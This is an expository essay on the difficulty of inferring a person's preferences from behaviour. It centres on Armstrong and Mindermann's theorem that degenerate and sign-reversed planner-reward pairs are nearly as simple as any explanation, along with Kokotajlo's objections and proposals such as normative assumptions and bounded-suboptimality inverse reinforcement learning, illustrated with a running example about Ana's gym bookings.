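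*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) allows for lasting mistakes, provided that there is a known upper limit on their size. Its learner watches several people pursue the same reward function imperfectly. For each person, it is given a number ε, the most that person's behaviour can fall short of the best possible. It keeps every reward function under which nobody falls short by more than their ε, and needs no formula for how people make mistakes.

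Adding another person can only remove candidate rewards, and the true reward remains if the limits are correct. Kim and colleagues prove that the surviving rewards come close to making the best policy optimal in either of two cases. In the first, some mixture of the observed behaviours is close to the best policy and the limits are small. In the second, for every seriously wrong reward, at least one person's limit rules it out, even if nobody's behaviour is close to the best policy.

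They tested the second case in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. Each simulated person knew only one shortcut and otherwise took the ordinary route. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal when scored by the inferred reward. As the number of people grew from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. For maximum-entropy IRL it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever people do often, and most people ignored most of the shortcuts.

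A similar experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and five simulated people who could each use one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The learned model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one person and 75.2% with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. That works when someone can recognise good performance, as with arithmetic, but it is harder when trying to find out what a person wants. The shared reward is also a strong assumption, since Ana's neighbours may want different things from their evenings.

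For Ana, the limit can determine the choice between Models B and D. Suppose one evening in four has a booking. If she wants the gym, as in Model B, her behaviour loses about 72.5% of what is at stake on an average evening. If she likes television and dislikes waste, as in Model D, it loses 5%. An observer who sets the limit at 10% rules out Model B, while one who sets it at 80% keeps both models.

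## Why reversed and empty readings are almost as simple as any other

An observer who limits Ana's losses to 10% rules out Model B, but somebody has to choose that limit. A general preference for simplicity may not remove the need for such choices. Scientists in every field use it to decide between theories, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it is much less useful for deciding between planner-reward pairs. For any policy, an explanation in which the person wants nothing is almost as short as the shortest explanation. Every explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite.

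### No free lunch for preferences

A *no-free-lunch theorem* shows that a learner cannot draw conclusions from data without making assumptions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a version that needs only counting. Suppose a learner wants to predict Ana's next ten evenings and treats every possible sequence of evenings as equally probable. All 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sequences fit the record so far, and in half of them she is at the gym on any given evening. The learner therefore gives the gym a 50% chance every time, whatever it has already seen. To do better, it needs a prior that favours some sequences over others, and the usual choice favours simple ones.

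Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward can go with any policy, given the right planner. Similarly, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward makes it produce that policy. A learner who knows Ana's policy therefore can't rule out any reward, and can rule out only the planners that never produce her policy. Watching Ana over the ten evenings will eventually show the learner which of the 1,024 sequences was right, but watching her on any number of evenings won't show which reward was right.

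A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short post about the theorem, shows how far apart the candidates can be. Someone drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. A learner could conclude that this person would rather not drink coffee but can't wake up without it. It could also conclude that the person wants heroin, because anyone who tried it would then seek it out, and is making a mistake by never trying it. Either conclusion fits everything the person does if it is paired with the right planner.

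Knowing how an agent works inside doesn't necessarily reveal what it wants. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a machine whose entire program is to keep pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, then press a second button until the outsider flips the switch back. The machine might want to press the first button and be forced to stop by the switch, it might want to press the second and be freed to do so by the switch, or the switch might change what it wants.

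*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) similarly proves that an observer who sees only the actions of someone using an AI system cannot identify a fixed bias in that person. The paper presents active intervention as the remedy. Intervention would not help Armstrong and Mindermann's learner, because it is already given what the person would do in any situation an intervention could create.

### At least half of the worst possible loss

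A helper who doesn't know what Ana wants might still try to limit the damage. The *regret* of a policy π under a reward R is how much it falls short of the best policy:

Reg(π, R) = max V_R(π′) − V_R(π),

where V_R(π) is the total reward that π can expect and the maximum runs over all policies π′. If every reward remains possible, then for any policy the helper follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over R and π′ of Reg(π′, R).

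In other words, under some reward the helper loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

The bound comes from research on faulty reward signals. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot that registers maximum reward in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. If any kind of fault is possible, the robot can't determine whether showers are good or its sensor is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to planners, which come between what a person wants and what a learner observes, as the sensor comes between the true reward and the robot.

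The proof pairs each reward with its reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann let rewards range from −1 to 1, so if R is possible, −R is too. A policy that earns V under R earns −V under −R. Let R be the reward with the widest gap between the best possible total, M, and the worst, m. If R is correct, the helper's regret is M − V. If −R is correct, the best possible total is −m, so the regret is V − m. These two regrets add up to M − m, which is the greatest regret any policy can have, so at least one of them is half that maximum or more.

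Suppose a helper decides whether Ana spends each evening at the gym or on another activity, and that she values one at 1 and the other at −1. Sending her to the gym every other evening gives her an average of 1 less per evening than the best plan, whichever activity she prefers. The worst plan gives her 2 less. If the helper sends her to the gym more or less often than every other evening, her average loss is greater than 1 under one of the two possible preferences.

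This can happen even if the helper doesn't consider every reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar bound for smaller sets of rewards, provided they are varied enough. In one of its examples, an agent moves between two places, and each of the two candidate rewards counts only the time spent in one of them. The agent can do no better than alternate, which loses half of the attainable value under either reward.

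These bounds describe the worst case, and the expected loss can be small if the helper has good reason to think one reward is far more probable than its reverse. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both Everitt and colleagues and Armstrong and Mindermann, and concludes that methods using only behaviour must make strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft thought that transferring the bound from corrupted rewards took little work, and advised them to emphasise their result about simplicity instead.

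### Three degenerate pairs

That result starts with three planner-reward pairs that we can build from a person's policy alone. For Ana, we ignore her occasional slips and take her policy π to be that she goes to the gym when she has a booking and watches television when she doesn't.

The *indifferent planner*, p_π, outputs the policy π whatever reward it receives, and we pair it with a reward of zero for everything. The *greedy planner*, p_g, takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and we pair it with R_π, which gives a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other. The *anti-greedy planner*, −p_g, takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and we pair it with −R_π.

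| Pair | Reward with a booking | Reward without a booking | How Ana chooses | What a helper would arrange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Gym 0, television 0 | Gym 0, television 0 | She follows π whatever she wants | Anything at all |
| (p_g, R_π) | Gym 1, television 0 | Gym 0, television 1 | She takes the highest reward | What she already does |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Gym −1, television 0 | Gym 0, television −1 | She takes the lowest reward | The opposite of what she does |

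All three pairs reproduce Ana's policy exactly. In the indifferent and greedy pairs she never makes a mistake, and in the anti-greedy pair she makes one every evening.

With only two kinds of evening, the greedy pair ranks Ana's options just as Model D does, so its degeneracy is easier to see when we extend it to everything she does. If she burns her toast and misses her bus, R_π rewards her for both. R_π is also the reward Lazzati and Metelli obtained by averaging all the candidates for someone who always acts optimally.

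### Why the degenerate pairs are short

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. We write it K_L because it depends on the programming language L. K_L has an exact definition, unlike the description lengths we assumed for Models A to D, but no general method can compute it.

Given a program for a compatible pair (p, R), a few more instructions apply p to R and output the policy π, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than any pair that produces it. Each degenerate pair, in turn, needs only a little more code than the policy. The indifferent planner adds an instruction to ignore the input, and R_π adds an instruction to output 1 if an action matches the policy and 0 otherwise. The zero reward takes almost no space, and the greedy planner needs little more than a loop that compares each action's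 reward with the best so far.

We can therefore turn any compatible pair into a degenerate one through a fixed series of short operations:

- (p, R) → π → p_π → (p_π, 0)
- (p, R) → π → R_π → (p_g, R_π)
- (p, R) → π → R_π → (p_g, R_π) → (−p_g, −R_π)

Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if neither these conversions nor changing (p, R) to (−p, −R) adds more than c bits to the complexity of any pair. They call a language *reasonable* if it meets this condition for a c that seems intuitively low. They exclude some contrived languages that fail this test.

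The proof is now short. Let (p*, R*) be the simplest pair compatible with π. Converting it gives (p_π, 0), so in a c-reasonable language

K_L(p*, R*) ≤ K_L(p_π, 0) ≤ K_L(p*, R*) + c.

The left inequality holds because no compatible pair is simpler than the simplest one. The same reasoning applies to the other two degenerate pairs, so all three are within c bits of the minimum.

The theorem shows only that these pairs are nearly the simplest. Even a small difference in length could matter a great deal to a Bayesian learner. Suppose the simplest pair takes a million bits and c is 200. A degenerate pair then takes at most 1,000,200 bits, only 0.02% more. But under a prior of 2^(−length), a difference of 200 bits makes the simplest pair about 10⁶⁰ times as probable. If the simplest pair were also a sensible one, the learner could safely ignore the degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann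 argue separately that sensible pairs are more complex.

The same reviewer objected that the constant in the draft's theorem could be large, and asked for an upper bound. The published paper includes the constant in its definition of a reasonable language but doesn't calculate it for any particular language. The size of the constant matters most in small examples. Two bits are enough to specify which of four policies Ana follows, so even a modest c would outweigh any difference between her models. The theorem is much more informative about a policy that covers a person's whole life, which might take millions of bits to describe.

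The assumption that the learner has perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment separates explaining behaviour from predicting it. A real learner has to do both, and simplicity can still help it predict what a person will do in situations it hasn't observed.

### A reward and its opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of any planner by

(−p)(R) = p(−R).

The negative planner, −p, reverses the reward it receives and then does what p would do with the result. If we give it −R, the two reversals cancel, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The reversed pair (−p, −R) therefore fits the behaviour exactly as well as the original pair (p, R).

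The reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Reversing both signs adds at most c bits in a c-reasonable language. Reversing them again restores the original pair, so the original is at most c bits longer than its reverse. Their complexities therefore differ by at most c bits.

This result is more troubling in one way than the one about degenerate pairs, because it applies to every compatible pair. Even if the sensible reading of a person were the simplest, its opposite would be at most c bits longer. A learner could still favour one of the two by a factor of up to 2^c, but the theorem doesn't establish which is shorter.

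Reversing Model D gives a strange picture of Ana, in which she dislikes television, enjoys wasting bookings, and reliably does what she likes least. The reverse of Model B is less strange. In it, she wants to watch television and does so when nothing is booked, but a booking makes her do the opposite of what she wants. An observer might recognise someone who feels obliged to attend classes she never wanted to take, in which case her friend should stop booking them.

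Opposite rewards can explain the same action even when both ways of choosing are sensible. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. She calls his bet. She may have done so because she wants the money and calculated that four tens are unlikely, or because she wants him to win and concluded from his confident play that he has them. An observer could tell from her program whether she was estimating his hand from the cards or from his behaviour, but only if the observer knew what the parts of the program stood for.

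Two cancelling minus signs are a problem when inferring preferences, even though a scientist can add them to any theory and nobody thinks this undermines physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates the difference with a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation will change the relative odds of the two theories, but this hardly matters because both make the same predictions. With preferences, a helper takes the reward out of the planner-reward pair and acts on it without the planner that cancelled the reversal.

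### Counting running time

These proofs concern program length. In a note introducing Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah points out that they don't clearly extend to every regulariser, although he thinks they suggest that other regularisers would fail too.

One alternative is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones. This seems to count against the greedy pair, because p_g has to find the reward of every available action, and R_π runs the whole policy to compute each reward. With 1,000 actions, the pair takes about 1,000 times as long as the policy alone.

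Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of this kind. Let l(p) and l(R) be the lengths of the programs for the planner and the reward, and t the time they take to produce an action together. The measures are the smallest possible values of

Kt = l(p) + l(R) + log t and KT = l(p) + l(R) + t.

With Kt, taking 1,000 times as long adds only about 10 bits, using logarithms to base 2. With KT, the penalty could be enormous.

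Neither measure removes the indifferent pair. If a compatible pair is short and fast, running its planner on its reward computes the policy with about the same length and running time. If we put that computation inside an indifferent planner and add a reward of zero, we get a degenerate pair with almost the same score.

The greedy pair can also avoid the penalty if the planner may read the reward's program instead of only evaluating it. We write R_π as a recognisable wrapper around the program for π. If the planner finds this wrapper, it runs π once and takes the resulting action. Otherwise it compares rewards as usual. It makes the same choices as the greedy planner for every reward, but no longer runs the policy 1,000 times. The same trick works for the anti-greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof, and the planner's extra access is open to dispute, but the indifferent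 pair does not need that access.

### Penalising one part, or balancing the two

Penalizing only the reward's complexity doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair uses the zero reward, and no reward is simpler. Penalizing only the planner's complexity favors the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, because their planners are very short and all the detail is in the reward.

A penalty on the reward's complexity does become useful once the planner is fixed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes 2018 work by Orseau and colleagues that uses a simplicity prior over rewards and assumes an *ε-greedy* planner, which usually takes the best action and occasionally acts at random. This assumption excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy planners. R_π remains possible, but it is about as long as the policy, whereas a short reward such as "win the game" can explain a long series of chess moves.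 However, the assumption about the planner also excludes Model B.

In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader suggests choosing a simple reward that the person pursues effectively, but notes that this tends to find simple intermediate aims. For example, someone who works hard to earn money may want it only for what it buys, but "get money" could be a simpler reward than anything they plan to spend it on.

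Others have suggested that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we can combine them. We can divide a person's situations into two groups by some simple rule, then use the indifferent pair in one group and the greedy pair in the other. For example, on evenings when Ana has a booking, she goes to the gym regardless of her reward, which is zero. On other evenings, she gets a reward of 1 for watching television, so she watches it. By choosing where to divide the situations, we can split the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove that this is the simplest balanced pair, but they see no reason to think a sensible one would be simpler. They add that most such proposals seem designed to escape the theorem, not based on any understanding of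 planners and rewards.

### Ruling the pairs out by hand

A learner could also be told that these explanations are wrong. Armstrong agrees that this is easy for any particular reward, since it takes at most one bit. Two statements are enough for the examples in the post. The first, that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational, removes the degenerate pairs. The second, that an apparent preference is genuine, removes the reversed pair.

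But other pairs that are almost as bad would remain. We could say that Ana is greedy every day except 29 February, when she is anti-greedy, and reverse her rewards on that date to match. This explanation gives her preferences and makes her neither always rational nor always anti-rational, yet it is only slightly longer than the greedy pair. If we exclude it, we can make another like it by choosing a different date. Armstrong concludes that a learner would need a huge amount of extra information to reach the intended reward, and that supplying it would amount to writing the reward by hand.

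One commenter disagrees, arguing that simple tests can remove many bad rewards at once. In the commenter's example, a person picks up a knife in the kitchen and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. An anti-rational reading implies that they wanted to be stabbed, which seems reason enough to reject it and many readings like it. This is a fair reply to counting exclusions one at a time. But such readings fit the behaviour perfectly, so the example counts against them only if we assume that people generally want what they choose in cases like this. Armstrong wanted to see the tests written out before having any confidence in them, and neither side estimated how many bad rewards the tests would leave.

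A commenter on *reward learning summary* proposes a prior that treats whole classes of planners differently. It scores each planner by the average reward it would earn if its reward function were chosen at random, and makes higher-scoring planners more probable. The commenter's reasoning is that evolution is more likely to produce planners that are good at achieving their goals.

To try this on Ana's evenings, we draw each reward uniformly between −1 and 1 and give her a booking half of the time. The greedy planner scores 1/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. The indifferent planner scores 0 because it ignores the rewards, and the anti-greedy planner scores −1/3. Model B's planner scores 1/6 because it follows her wishes only when she has a booking, and its reverse scores −1/6. In general, if every reward is as probable as its opposite, reversing a planner changes the sign of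 its score. This prior can therefore distinguish a reading from its reverse, which simplicity could not do.

It does not rule out the greedy pair, whose planner has the highest score. It also favours Model D's nearly faultless planner over Model B's before the learner has seen any evenings, because it assumes that people are good at getting what they want.

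## Whether the reading people would endorse is the simplest one

A learner needs a special prior of this kind only if a plain preference for short explanations would lead it to the wrong pair, and nobody has proved that it would. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the shortest pair that fits a person's policy. It doesn't establish the length of the *intended pair*, the one people would accept as a reasonable account of what the person wants and where the person goes wrong. A learner that favours short explanations will find the intended pair if it is the shortest of all, but will reject it if it is much longer than the degenerate ones.

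### The conjecture and its rival

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is much longer than the minimum length. They cannot prove this, because they have no formal definition of a "reasonable" pair. They use "reasonable" to mean compatible with human judgements about rationality. They point out that a formal definition would probably solve the problem, since a learner could then search for the pair that best meets it. They base their conjecture on how detailed human biases are, how varied people's judgements about those biases are, and the failure of earlier attempts to find a simple method.

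In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that none of this is much evidence against a rival hypothesis, that the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy. The theorem is consistent with this hypothesis. An indifferent planner needs a program for the person's policy. If the shortest such program applies the intended planner to the intended reward, then the indifferent planner contains the intended pair plus an instruction to ignore its own input, so it is slightly longer than the intended pair.

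The table shows both possibilities with invented lengths in bits, taking c to be 200.

| Pair | If the conjecture is true | If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest compatible pair | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Indifferent pair | 1,000,200 | 1,000,200 |
| Intended pair | 1,050,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reverse of the intended pair | 1,049,800 to 1,050,200 | 1,000,000 to 1,000,200 |

The indifferent pair is within 200 bits of the minimum in both columns, which is all the theorem requires. But a learner with a prior of 2^(−length) would consider the indifferent pair 2^49,800 times as probable as the intended one in the first column, and the intended pair 2^200 times as probable as the indifferent one in the second.

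There is some reason to expect descriptions of behaviour to be shorter when they include wants. One critic of Armstrong's view gives the example of an ice hockey match, in which the teams change ends after the first period. If we had described only how each team's players move, we would then have to rewrite the whole description, but if we had separated what each team wants from how it plays, we would need to change only which goal it is attacking. This supports the idea that some short description includes wants, but not that those wants are the ones people would endorse.

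### The detail in human biases

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the first support for their conjecture with *anchoring*, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects a person's judgement. In a study by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. An intended pair must imply how strong this bias is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it differs between individuals. We could calculate from the pair how much the person loses through mistakes in every situation, so it must contain a great deal of numerical information, almost none of which is in the degenerate pairs.

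They suggest that people underestimate all this because of *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that tasks people find easy can be very hard to program. Most of us can recognise a biased decision without being able to write down how we do it.

Kokotajlo answers that the intended pair can be very long and still be the shortest. Any program that generates the policy of a human brain in a varied world will be long, whatever its structure. Much of the detail about anchoring is also part of the policy, so if a high number makes someone pay more for chocolate, an indifferent planner has to reproduce that too. The intended pair adds a claim about which price reflects what the chocolate is worth to the person, and we cannot tell from the experiment's figures how many bits that claim requires.

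### Disagreement about what counts as a mistake

The second argument is that someone who knew a person's whole policy would still have to make many choices to arrive at one reasonable pair. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison by Joan Miller, in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. The order of survey questions can also affect what people say about their own values. An intended pair would therefore contain information about whoever drew it up, including their culture and how they were asked.

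Kokotajlo replies that a pair can contain more information than the policy without being longer than the policy's shortest program. Any way of generating a policy contains information that the policy itself does not. Similarly, physical laws imply what would happen in circumstances that never arise. A complete history of the world leaves this out, but the laws may still be part of the shortest description of that history.

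This reply is correct about length, but the disagreement raises another difficulty for his hypothesis. If Americans and Indians endorse different pairs for the same person, at most one of those pairs can be the single shortest. Suppose reasonable people differ over 500 separate habits, each of which could be a bias or a preference. That gives 2⁵⁰⁰ candidate pairs, and the simplest would have to be the right one. An opponent of Kokotajlo's argued similarly that if N pairs are about equally simple, the chance that the intended one is the simplest is about 1/N. Kokotajlo objected that the simplest pair is not a random draw, because most rivals to a good theory are the same theory with something added. That is true of the reading in which Ana changes her nature every 29 February, but less clearly true when two people disagree about whether her evenings in front of the television are a weakness,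 since neither account is the other with something added.

### The failure of earlier searches

People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for inferring preferences from behaviour. Revealed preference is explicit, but it treats every failure as a choice. *Reflective equilibrium*, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they agree, is still underdefined and disputed. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence, though not proof, that no simple method exists.

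Kokotajlo points out that physicists have not finished their search either. They don't work through every possible theory starting with the shortest, and neither does anyone who studies preferences. The failure of the methods people have tried is therefore weak evidence about what an exhaustive search would find.

### How much information a bias adds

Armstrong has a more direct argument that the intended pair must be longer. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* states it briefly: a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's full policy. Let b be the *bias function*, which gives the size of the person's mistake in each situation. We can calculate both the policy π and b from the intended pair. Leaving out small terms,

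K(p, R) ≥ K(π, b) ≈ K(π) + K(b | π),

where K(b | π) is the number of extra bits needed to specify b once we have the shortest program for π. The intended pair must exceed the policy's complexity by at least that amount.

Armstrong compares this to two computer files, each compressed as far as possible. One unpacks into a picture, and the other into the same picture plus a second, complicated one. If the second picture is even partly independent of the first, the second file must be larger. The degenerate pairs are like the first file because their bias functions are almost blank.

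Kokotajlo objects that this assumes what Armstrong needs to prove. If the shortest program for the policy already consists of the intended planner and reward, a few more instructions are enough to compute b from it. K(b | π) is then close to zero, and the two files are almost the same size. Armstrong accepts that this is possible but says someone has to give a reason to believe it. Nobody has found a simple route from policy to biases, and he takes this as evidence against the possibility.

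However, a route is simple in this sense if its instructions are short, and short instructions can take impossibly long to carry out. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy has a million bits. We could run every program of that length side by side until one produced the policy, then read off its planner and its reward. These instructions would fit on a page, and if Kokotajlo is right, following them would find the biases. But there are about 10^301,030 programs to run. We would therefore expect nobody to have found a usable method, whether or not a short one exists.

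One reader of the short version objects that behaviour also contains a lot of information that has nothing to do with preferences. The reply is that "people are fully rational and always do what they want" explains all human behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation with biases. This restates the conjecture without supporting it. Under Kokotajlo's hypothesis, the explanation without biases would be slightly longer.

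### Laws and initial conditions

Kokotajlo also argues that if the case for the conjecture shows that simplicity cannot find a person's preferences, it should also show that simplicity cannot find the laws of nature. Physicists explain the events of the world, E, by laws L that act on initial conditions C. The equation L(C) = E has the same form as p(R) = π, and it has degenerate solutions too. C could be empty while L states that exactly the events in E happen, or C could be the whole of E while L does nothing. Both solutions are at most slightly longer than the shortest one. The true laws and conditions are also complicated and contain information that E lacks, and physicists have not yet found them despite a long search.

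A degenerate solution predicts E perfectly, which may be most of what physicists want, but they also ask what would have happened in other circumstances. In Kokotajlo's example, someone asks whether publishing nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. If the laws are only a list of what happened, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so the laws imply that publishing the codes would have been harmless. A government that believed this would be as badly misled as a helper with the wrong reward.

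A learner may be able to answer such questions without separating laws from conditions. It could find a short program that predicts events, give the program a record in which somebody publishes the codes, and see what the program predicts next. Ana's friend can't do the same, because no prediction of Ana's evenings settles whether to book another class.

Physicists also see the same laws act on many different conditions, since every dropped stone provides a new starting point and a new result. But nobody observes the reward that a person's planner acts on, so there is no series of known rewards to test the planner against. Some of Kokotajlo's opponents add that physics probably does run on simple laws, while they would be astonished if a human brain contained a reward that drives everything the person does.

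The two sides also disagree about reversed pairs. Armstrong says that simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a pair from its reverse, whatever the length of the intended pair. Kokotajlo answers that anyone can add two cancelling changes to any theory, so Armstrong's argument would make simplicity useless in every subject. But the changes stop cancelling once a helper acts on the reward alone, and the reversed pair is not clearly an ordinary theory with something added. An engineer can write the same machine as one that maximises a reward or one that minimises a cost, and neither program is obviously longer. So even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, the pair that contains what Ana wants may be only one or two bits shorter than its reverse.

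The physics comparison is most effective against the three informal supports, which apply about as well to physical laws as to preferences. It gives no positive reason to think that the intended pair is the shortest. It also depends on simplicity being a sound guide in science, which philosophers still debate. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) defend learning algorithms that favour simple hypotheses as a pragmatic basis for practical methods, but not as proof that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief.

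### Why Kokotajlo also doubts that simplicity is enough

Kokotajlo argues that Armstrong and Mindermann have not made their case, but he suspects that their conclusion is right. One reason for his suspicion is that program length ignores running time. A universe with simple laws might eventually produce intelligent beings who simulate our universe and write out one person's entire policy. "Run that universe until the policy appears, then read it" could be a very short program for the policy, and it contains nothing like the intended pair. He thinks a measure that also penalises slow programs might work better, though he is unsure. The indifferent pair stays near the minimum under such measures too, but the intended pair might be simpler still.

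He also expects that better theories of the brain will not divide a person into one planner and one reward. The shortest program for someone's behaviour may have many parts, and people would have to debate which of them a helper should respect and which it should try to improve on. This is a serious problem for the hypothesis he defends, because the intended planner and reward can't be read off a program that has no separate reward.

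Kokotajlo uses another example to test whether we already rely on simplicity to judge what people want. Someone says they care about the poor, but gives little, gives conspicuously and chooses ineffective charities. We could say that they want to help and add a separate excuse for each failing, or that they want others to think they care. Both accounts fit, but the second is much simpler. If we conclude that the person doesn't care, we seem to be relying on simplicity, but we need some other standard if we think the more complicated account could still be accurate. Kokotajlo leans towards the first view but does not treat the case as decisive.

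### What people say about their own mistakes

The argument so far has treated behaviour as the only evidence. What Ana says is behaviour too, because a policy covers everything she does. If she says from the sofa, "I should be at the gym", the planner and reward have to account for that sentence like any other action. The sentence seems to support Model B, but a defender of Model D can say that Ana likes television and also likes to sound energetic.

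Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* works through a small case. Someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and then says whether they are happy with the gift. This person says "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the phone. Let a be how much more they value the sword than the phone, and b how much they value saying "happy" rather than "unhappy" in general. Let u be the extra value of saying "happy" after the sword, and v the extra value of saying it after the phone. A fully rational person will speak this way if

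b + u ≥ 0 ≥ b + v,

and a fully anti-rational person will do so if both inequalities are reversed. Neither condition mentions a, so the person's words reveal nothing about which gift they prefer.

We can change this by assuming that expressions of regret are accurate, which makes *a* at least zero. The person may still be anti-rational, in which case they want the sword, try to lie about it and fail. If we also see them trying to get the sword, simplicity becomes useful, because a planner that is rational about both gifts and speech is shorter than one that is rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech.

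But people are not always sincere when they express regret. Similarly, someone thanking a formal relative for a present may say they are delighted whatever they feel. We could list the exceptions, but a long list leaves the learner with the original problem of separating real wants from complicated biases. According to *Normative assumptions answers emotions and narratives*, training the learner on examples of lies does not avoid this problem, because somebody has to label the lies, and the labels are also human statements.

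A commenter on *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Suppose Ana watches television in the evenings but disapproves of doing so. The commenter reasons that her wants are the same when she acts and when she judges, so the difference between the two responses must come from bias. This comparison could reduce the number of labels a learner needs. But it assumes that wants stay fixed between acting and judging, and the difference alone doesn't show which response is more biased. Ana may be too tired to act on her wants in the evening, or too eager to seem disciplined when she judges herself.

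The same issue arises when developers train AI systems on people's stated comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that every such method relies, openly or not, on a model of how people produce their answers, and that a poor model can lead to a poor estimate of the reward. They study whether developers can influence people to answer more in line with the model.

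### Inside the algorithm

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, so a learner might do better by examining how they reach their decisions. The poker player Alice, who may want Bob's money or may want to please him by losing, is Armstrong's main example. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* imagines that she decides by calculating

estimate = k × h₁ + (1 − k) × h₂.

Here h₁ is her chance of winning judged from the cards, which is high, and h₂ is her chance judged from Bob's manner, which is low because he seems confident. The number k, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight she gives to the cards.

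| Alice's rule | Judging by the cards (k = 1) | Judging by Bob's manner (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Call if the estimate is above 0.5 | Calls, hoping to win | Folds, to avoid losing more |
| Call if the estimate is below 0.5 | Folds, to avoid winning | Calls, hoping to lose |

Her call is consistent with two of the four programs, one that aims to win money and one that aims to lose. We could tell which she is running from her code, but only if we had labelled h₂ correctly. If Alice thinks Bob is a bluffer, his confidence may be a sign that his hand is weak. The program that folds when h₂ is low would then fold a hand Alice expected to win, even though its code is the same.

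Armstrong suggests ways to justify a label for part of the program. If h₂ falls after Bob reveals a good hand and rises after he reveals a bad one, it looks like a real estimate of Alice's chances. A harder example comes from Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue and a partner guesses the card it refers to. Bob says "Aquatic" to indicate "Dolphin", and Alice chooses "New York". Her picture of how Bob connects words is wrong, and it gets worse with every round. We might suspect that she is trying to lose, but if that picture belongs to a larger model of Bob, which she uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, it is more reasonable to say that she is trying to understand him and failing. Both tests depend on how part of the program relates to the world, which we could not learn from its behaviour in a single game.

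People usually feel they could tell what Alice wants without seeing any code, by watching how she responds when Bob flirts, listening to what she tells her closest friends, or seeing what she does if she glimpses his cards. *Figuring out what Alice wants* argues that this works in practice because we already assume a lot about how people behave. An agent could love Bob and still act in every situation exactly as a money-lover would. No observation of her behaviour could rule her out, and we dismiss her because she doesn't fit our idea of a human being.

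### Evidence from the brain

Armstrong proposes looking for preferences in people's mental models, in which they imagine situations and label some outcomes as better than others. He treats each labelled model as part of what the person wants. The proposal avoids the theorem about policies, because two people with the same policy can have different mental models. It also needs the normative assumption that these labels are what we should count as preferences.

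In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a critic objected that when Ana imagines what her friend would like, her brain contains labels that belong to her picture of the friend, and a learner must not count them as her own wants. The learner must also decide whether reflexes express values. The critic doubted that neuroscientists had good enough data or models to do any of this, or would have them within ten years. Armstrong replied that brain research could at least establish whether people are sincere when they call anchoring a bias, but conceded that most of what he had in mind was still close to science fiction.

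Armstrong hopes to find the assumptions people use to interpret one another and give those to a learner. The critic objected that these are no easier to identify than preferences themselves, and Armstrong agreed. But he thinks a learner could apply the assumptions to everyone once it had them, whereas learning one person's values does not reveal anyone else's.

### Choosing the assumptions

A learner can use a normative assumption to change its prior, or to make a further adjustment after it observes something such as regret. Armstrong holds that these assumptions help to define what a person's reward is, so they are not true or false in themselves. We can judge only whether the resulting definition is good.

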